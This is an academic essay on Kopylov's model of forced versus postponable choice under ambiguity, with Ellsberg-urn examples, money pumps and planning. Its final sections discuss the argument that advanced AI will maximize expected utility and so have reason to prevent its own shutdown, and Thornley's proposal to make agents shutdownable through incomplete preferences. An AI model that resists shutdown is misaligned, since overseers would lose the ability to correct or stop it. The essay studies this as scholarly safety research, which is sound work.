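No study seems to have estimated Kopylov's full model. Estimating it would require forced and firm values for an event and its complement from the same people, with real information arriving in between. None of the works that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing Kopylov has a title that suggests such an estimate. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a plan to let subjects defer some choices within lists, which resembles the procedure for firm values. But their options are lotteries, so the design tests doubts about tastes rather than odds.

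### How much is waiting worth?

The firm preference reveals whether the decision maker would rather wait, but even perfect data on both rankings would not reveal how much she would pay to do so. An observer would need her preferences over menus to measure that, and Kopylov shows that different menu preferences can produce the same two rankings.

He gives two formulas as examples. Both use a probability distribution μ over the beliefs she may hold at the interim stage, whose average is p. Both give weight 1−ε to the average value of the menu under μ, assuming that she picks the best act after learning the news. They differ in what receives the weight ε:

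- **Ambiguity vanishes:** she expects to learn the news before choosing, but gives extra weight to the news that is worst for the whole menu.
- **Ambiguity may persist:** she behaves as if, with probability ε, she will learn nothing and will have to choose by the maxmin rule.

Suppose that the 60 balls are either all green or all blue, with equal chances, and that ε is 1/2. She can commit to red, which is worth 1/3, or keep red and blue open. If she keeps both open, she will bet on red if the balls turn out to be green, winning with probability 1/3, and on blue if they turn out to be blue, winning with probability 2/3. Her average chance of winning is 1/2 and her worst-case chance is 1/3, so the menu is worth 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12. This is 1/12 more than committing to red, so waiting is worth the same as an extra 1/12 chance of winning $100.

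The formula with persistent ambiguity also gives 5/12, because without news she would bet on red, which has a security level of 1/3. The two formulas give different values for a menu of green and blue. If she is sure to learn the composition, one of these bets will have 60 winning balls, so the menu is worth 2/3. If she may learn nothing, she may have to choose between two bets with security levels of 0, so the menu is worth only 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3. Committing to either colour today is worth 1/6 under both formulas. She therefore waits under both, but she would pay three times as much to do so if she expected the ambiguity to vanish.

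A price for waiting can also distinguish people who have the same Δ but different future beliefs. Someone who considers every number of green balls from 0 to 60 equally likely has the same Δ and p as the person in this example. However, if she expects the composition to be announced, the menu of green and blue is worth only about 0.42 to her, because the announcement will usually reveal a mixture of colours.

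Menu data require stronger assumptions about behaviour, so Kopylov works with two rankings of single acts. In *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017) study an agent who keeps her options open whenever she is in doubt. They show that, under the usual independence and continuity conditions for menus, even the slightest indecisiveness means that she can never prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. She could not, for example, want to remove a temptation from her future choices.

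### Other reasons to postpone

*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) models three causes of deferral that an observer could confuse. An indecisive person accepts any option offered alone but defers when she cannot identify a best one. A person with a minimum standard defers when nothing on the menu meets it, even if there is only one option. An overloaded person chooses from simple menus but defers from complex ones. All three choose consistently when they do not defer.

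Kopylov's firm preference compares two acts at a time, which makes choice overload unlikely, but a person may still defer because they dislike both options. Offering each option by itself tests for this. In the first experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 58 people paid to postpone even when the menu had only one headset. The researchers excluded them, leaving 86 subjects in the group that could postpone. Motives other than indecision may therefore be common, and an experimenter who offered only pairs would mistake them for incomplete preferences.

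Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, doubts that people always defer because they expect to learn more. People hire portfolio managers whose better information does not justify the fee, and put off decisions about their pensions when they have little left to learn. In Hill's model, a person has a nested family of sets of probability measures and consults a larger set for more important decisions. If one option is best under every measure in that set, she takes it. Otherwise, she defers if the discomfort of deciding without enough confidence outweighs the cost of deferring, and if it does not, she maximizes expected utility under the single measure at the centre of the family.

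The two models differ in ways an experiment could test. Raising the stakes can make Hill's agent defer more, whereas Firm Independence implies that Kopylov's agent gives the same answer whether she faces two bets for certain or only if a coin lands heads. Hill's agent may also pay to defer when she expects no new information. When forced to choose, Kopylov's agent can make the typical Ellsberg choices, but Hill's agent does not, because she falls back on a single measure when deferring is too expensive.

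### Other ways to complete the ranking

Kopylov's formula is one way to complete an incomplete ranking. Frick and colleagues' rule, which averages the worst and best cases, differs from it most clearly on bets on green and blue. Both bets range from 0 to 2/3, so that rule always ranks them equally. Kopylov's agent prefers green once a hint makes green more likely than blue under p, even if the ranges stay the same. A strict preference between the two bets would therefore be evidence for a separate current belief.

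Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty*, use a different incomplete ranking. Their agent ranks one act at least as high as another if both its worst case and its best case are at least as good. When she has to choose between acts that this leaves unranked, she uses a weighted average of the two cases. Her incomplete ranking decides more pairs than the unanimity rule does. For example, it treats green and blue as equal, so she would commit to green immediately if it paid an extra dollar. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to when she should wait, since she would regret that commitment if she then learned that the urn held 50 blue balls.

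Complete preferences can also fail to be transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) discusses "justifiable" preferences, which rank f at least as high as g if at least one measure in the set supports this. They rank every pair, but red is tied with green, and green is tied with red plus a dollar, although red plus a dollar is better than red. Kopylov's forced preference avoids this intransitivity by giving up full independence.

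Kopylov left open a mixture with separate weights for p, the worst case and the best case, and it still seems to lack axioms for a general Δ. Bardier and colleagues list several later variants of the worst-and-best-case rule but describe none that adds a current belief in this way. The gap matters for measurement because, if a person also gives the best case a weight γ, Kopylov's ratio of shortfalls equals ε − γ instead of ε. With a uniform p, someone who gives 0.6 to the worst case and 0.1 to the best case values every bet on Ellsberg's urn the same as someone who gives them 0.5 and 0.

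## Whether such an agent can be exploited or must maximize expected utility

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to behave as expected-utility maximizers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument for this view to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this argument, if an agent violates an axiom of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Agents that lose resources this way are less competent, and developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent. The conclusion is that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximize expected utility. This worries safety researchers because such an agent would usually have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals.

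Bales thinks the argument fails as it stands, because nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but that is not a sure loss. This objection doesn't settle whether Kopylov's agent can be exploited, since both of her rankings are continuous. She departs from expected utility because her firm preference is incomplete and her forced preference violates independence. Any conclusion about whether money pumps work against her has to be inferred from Kopylov's model.

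### Money pumps for completeness

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a simple money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent holds A and has a preferential gap between A and B. She also has a gap between B and A minus a dollar. She may therefore swap A for B, and then B for A minus a dollar, although she could have kept A for free. In the urn example, A could be a bet on red plus a dollar whatever colour is drawn, and B could be a bet on green.

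Her preferences permit these swaps but do not require them, so Gustafsson also constructs a version that forces the loss. The exploiter makes up to four offers for A, and accepting one ends the dealings. The offers are A minus a dollar, A minus two dollars, B, and B minus a dollar, in that order. The agent reasons backwards:

- At the fourth offer she might accept B minus a dollar, since she does not rank it against A.
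- At the third she therefore accepts B, to avoid ending up with B minus a dollar.
- At the second she might accept A minus two dollars, since she does not rank it against B.
- At the first she therefore accepts A minus a dollar, and so pays a dollar for what she already had.

The first and third offers work only if she is cautious, meaning that she refuses to give up a sure thing when she might end up with a worse version of it and could not end up with anything she prefers.

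The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can block these pumps with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent who has swapped A for B refuses A minus a dollar. With the four offers, she can safely refuse B, because she knows that she will then refuse B minus a dollar and keep A. If her strict preferences are transitive and she plans ahead, the policy never makes her choose against a preference.

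Gustafsson considers a similar rule and objects that only the options still available should matter. At the fourth offer, her earlier refusal of B does not make B minus a dollar any worse than A. Thornley answers that AI designers do not need to settle what is rational. They only need to build an agent that keeps to the policy, which is clearly possible.

Kopylov's agent avoids these pumps without the policy. When she has to choose now, she accepts a swap only if the new act has at least as high a value of U. If she learns nothing between trades, U never falls over a series of swaps, so she cannot start with A and end with A minus a dollar. With ε at 1/2, she declines the first swap on the urn, because red plus a dollar is worth about 0.34 to her and green only 1/6.

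A trader might still charge her for waiting. Suppose she pays $2 to postpone the choice between red and green, no announcement comes, and she picks red, as she would have done at the start. She has lost $2 for nothing, and a trader could do this to her repeatedly. However, Gustafsson counts a series of trades as a money pump only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. If she knows that no information is coming, Kopylov's model gives her no reason to wait. If she pays anyway, perhaps because she dislikes committing herself, the loss is her own doing. If news might come, the fee buys her a chance to switch to green. The news may favour red, but an expected-utility maximizer who pays for information takes the same risk.

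### A money pump for ambiguity aversion

Thornley suspects that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms fail too, because they assume completeness. This objection would not protect Kopylov's agent from these arguments, because the agent's forced preference is complete. The objection is also only partly true, because Gustafsson assumes completeness when arguing for the stronger versions of independence but not for the weak version, which the typical Ellsberg choices violate.

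Kopylov's model doesn't specify how the agent responds to news, which we need to know to see how she could lose money. We assume that she updates every measure in Δ, including p, by Bayes' rule and keeps the same ε. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, calls updating measure by measure the standard benchmark for agents with several measures. We also assume that her utility is proportional to money, with $5 worth 0.05.

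With ε at 1/2 and a uniform p, she holds a bet on red-or-green, which is worth 1/2 to her. She pays a trader $5 to swap it for a bet on green-or-blue, which is worth 2/3. Someone then draws the ball and announces whether it is green. If it is not, her new bet wins only on blue, and her old one would win only on red. Her updated p gives red and blue 1/2 each. Across Δ, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of blue from 0 to 2/3. The bet on red is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, and the bet on blue is worth 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4, so she pays another $5 to swap back.

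| Ball drawn | If she had kept red-or-green | After trading |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $90 |
| Green | $100 | $95 |
| Blue | $0 | −$10 |

She is worse off whatever colour the ball is. At first she likes green-or-blue because the two colours hedge each other, but once she learns that the ball is not green, she loses the hedge and red becomes the more secure bet.

Each swap is worth ε/3 to her. If ε were 0, she would pay for neither swap, even though Δ and the gaps in her firm preference would be the same, so the gaps alone do not cause the loss. The pump would also disappear if Δ contained only p. It requires offers that expire, because her firm preference does not rank the two bets and she would rather wait for the announcement if she could.

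### Planning ahead

Whether she loses depends on how she plans. A naive agent picks the best plan available at each moment without considering whether she will follow it. She plans to buy green-or-blue and hold it, which is worth 0.62 after the fee, then changes her mind when she hears that the ball is not green. A foresighted agent predicts that she would swap back, so the first swap is worth only 0.41 to her. She therefore keeps red-or-green and loses nothing.

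Gustafsson's money pumps are designed to exploit foresighted agents too, and one can be adapted to the urn. Suppose the agent starts with green-or-blue, and the trader will offer a free swap to red-or-green if the ball turns out not to be green. She knows she will accept, so her current bet is effectively red-or-green, worth 1/2. She would rather pay $5 now to cancel the future offer and keep green-or-blue, worth 0.62. But she could have kept green-or-blue for free by refusing the later swap.

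A resolute agent makes the best plan and keeps to it. She avoids the loss by refusing the later swap, but she has to hold a bet on blue that she values at 1/4 when she could have one on red that she values at 5/12. Resoluteness is therefore harder to defend than Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences, which never requires an agent to choose something she likes less. Gustafsson considers resoluteness irrational, because the plan no longer serves the agent's aims once she prefers to abandon it. A designer might still want an agent that can keep to such a plan.

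Changing the updating rule might not help, because Gustafsson's pump against Ellsberg preferences works even if the agent learns nothing about the urn. Using Kopylov's numbers, suppose she holds a bet on red-or-blue if a coin lands heads and on green if it lands tails. This gives her a half chance of winning whatever the ball's colour. After the toss, she will pay $5 to swap red-or-blue for green-or-blue if the coin landed heads, or green for red if it landed tails. Before the toss, these swaps also give her a half chance overall, so they would leave her with the same odds and $5 less. If she foresees this, she will pay $4 beforehand to make the trader go away. This assumes that she values the bets the same way whether the coin is tossed before or after the ball is drawn. If she instead averages the forced values of the two bets, her starting position is worth only 1/3, and she is happy to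 make the swaps.

### Replies from defenders of ambiguity aversion

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, responds to the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who use such problems to argue that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Nehring points out that one could instead start from the premise that ambiguity aversion is rational and conclude that people may simply have to live with difficulties in planning over time. This is a fair defense of human decision makers, but it does not show that a capable AI would accept avoidable losses.

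Nehring, though, considers ambiguity aversion only a "semi-rational" response that appears when people insist on making consistent choices across different menus. Nehring also notes that the unanimity rule, with measure-by-measure updating, avoids the inconsistency over time. In the urn example, the firm preference does not rank the two bets before or after the news, so it never reverses.

Another response is to restrict the set of measures. Epstein and Schneider (2003) studied "rectangular" sets, which contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the news with any member's beliefs after the news. A maxmin agent with such a set does not want to abandon her plans. Kopylov's agent chooses by the maxmin rule over Π, so she could enlarge Π until it is rectangular. In the urn example, the probability of red would then range from 1/5 to 5/9, even though she knows that it is 1/3.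 She would also prefer red-or-green to green-or-blue from the start, so she would avoid the pump only because she no longer made the typical Ellsberg choice.

### When she looks like an expected-utility maximizer

The agent's individual choices can look like expected-utility maximization even when ε is above 0. If a menu is closed and convex, so that it contains every mixture of its acts, then by the minimax theorem her chosen act has the highest expected utility on the menu under some measure in Π.

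That measure can change from one menu to the next. She would pay $5 for a bet on red rather than take a bet on green for free. An expected-utility maximizer would do this only if she expected at most 25.5 green balls. She would also pay $5 for a bet on green-or-blue rather than take a bet on red-or-blue for free, which an expected-utility maximizer would do only if she expected at least 34.5 green balls. No single measure fits both choices, though each fits some measure in Π.

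Without mixtures, even a single choice may not maximize expected utility under any probability measure. Suppose the agent can pick only green, blue or a lottery with a 1/4 chance of $100. She takes the lottery, because she values green and blue each as much as a 1/6 chance of $100. But at least one of those colours has a 1/3 chance or better however the 60 balls are divided, so no measure makes the lottery the best option. If she can also toss a coin between green and blue, she prefers that to the lottery, because it gives her a 1/3 chance under every division of the balls.

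The theorem also applies to whole plans. If a resolute agent chooses once among all plans and their mixtures, all her later actions fit a single measure. In the first trading example, a measure corresponding to at most 25.5 green balls would explain why she buys green-or-blue and keeps it. An observer could therefore describe her afterwards as an expected-utility maximizer, but could not rely on the same measure to predict her behaviour in a different situation.

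### Forced and postponable choices in the AI debate

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. They imagine two people who must agree before trading one pizza for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. They refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, so they can miss the chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni through two trades, which would benefit both. They could do better with a contract under which each gives up a veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities correctly, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and note that it may fail if the two people expect different trades.

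Their agent treats a gap in its preferences as a reason to keep what it has. Kopylov's agent does so only when she can wait, and uses a complete ranking when she cannot. Kopylov's model therefore supports part of their conclusion, since a complete ranking protects her from the money pumps used to argue for completeness. But completing a ranking need not make an agent maximize expected utility. Kopylov's agent maximizes U, which differs from expected utility unless ε is 0 or Δ has only one member.

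In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices. Petersen proposes a rule under which an agent picks any acceptable plan that is not worse than another plan it could have chosen earlier, and proves that this rule prevents sure losses for foresighted agents, and for naive ones under mild conditions on uncertainty. The proofs assume precise probabilities, so they apply to agents whose preferences are incomplete because of their tastes, but not to Kopylov's agent, whose preferences are incomplete because of her beliefs.

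Petersen also asks whether such an agent will gradually start to behave as if its preferences were complete. When new options can appear unexpectedly, some of its choices may become fixed, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. A critic replied that an agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and then follows it already behaves this way, and that behavior is what matters for shutdown. In Kopylov's model, an agent with incomplete preferences can make forced choices that look as if its preferences were complete, so the question is hard to settle by watching such choices.

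Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the purpose is to predict AI behaviour. He defines a preference by what an agent would choose between two options, which is close to Kopylov's forced preference. On that definition, Kopylov's agent has complete preferences even without a money pump argument, but she still violates independence.

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown. In the 2025 version of the proposal, designers train an agent to have preferences only between possible futures in which it runs for the same length of time. Because it has no preference between a short run and a long one, it should not give anything up to change when it is shut down. Kopylov's kind of incompleteness would not be enough. An agent deciding now whether to resist shutdown faces a forced choice, and Kopylov's agent ranks every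 pair of options in forced choices. His axioms also require the agent to have preferences between outcomes with known odds, while Thornley needs some preferences to be missing even when the agent knows exactly what will happen.

People may also have incomplete preferences that an AI needs to learn about. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may look irrational to the system, because she may choose at random and later reverse her choice. In their model, a system has less reason to defer to a person if it treats her as irrational and assigns too much certainty to its estimate of her preferences.

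Kopylov's agent makes stable choices when forced to choose, so those choices might show no hesitation. A system could then wrongly infer that she believes red is more likely than green, when she is only being cautious. Developers could avoid this by also asking people whether they would rather wait for more information.
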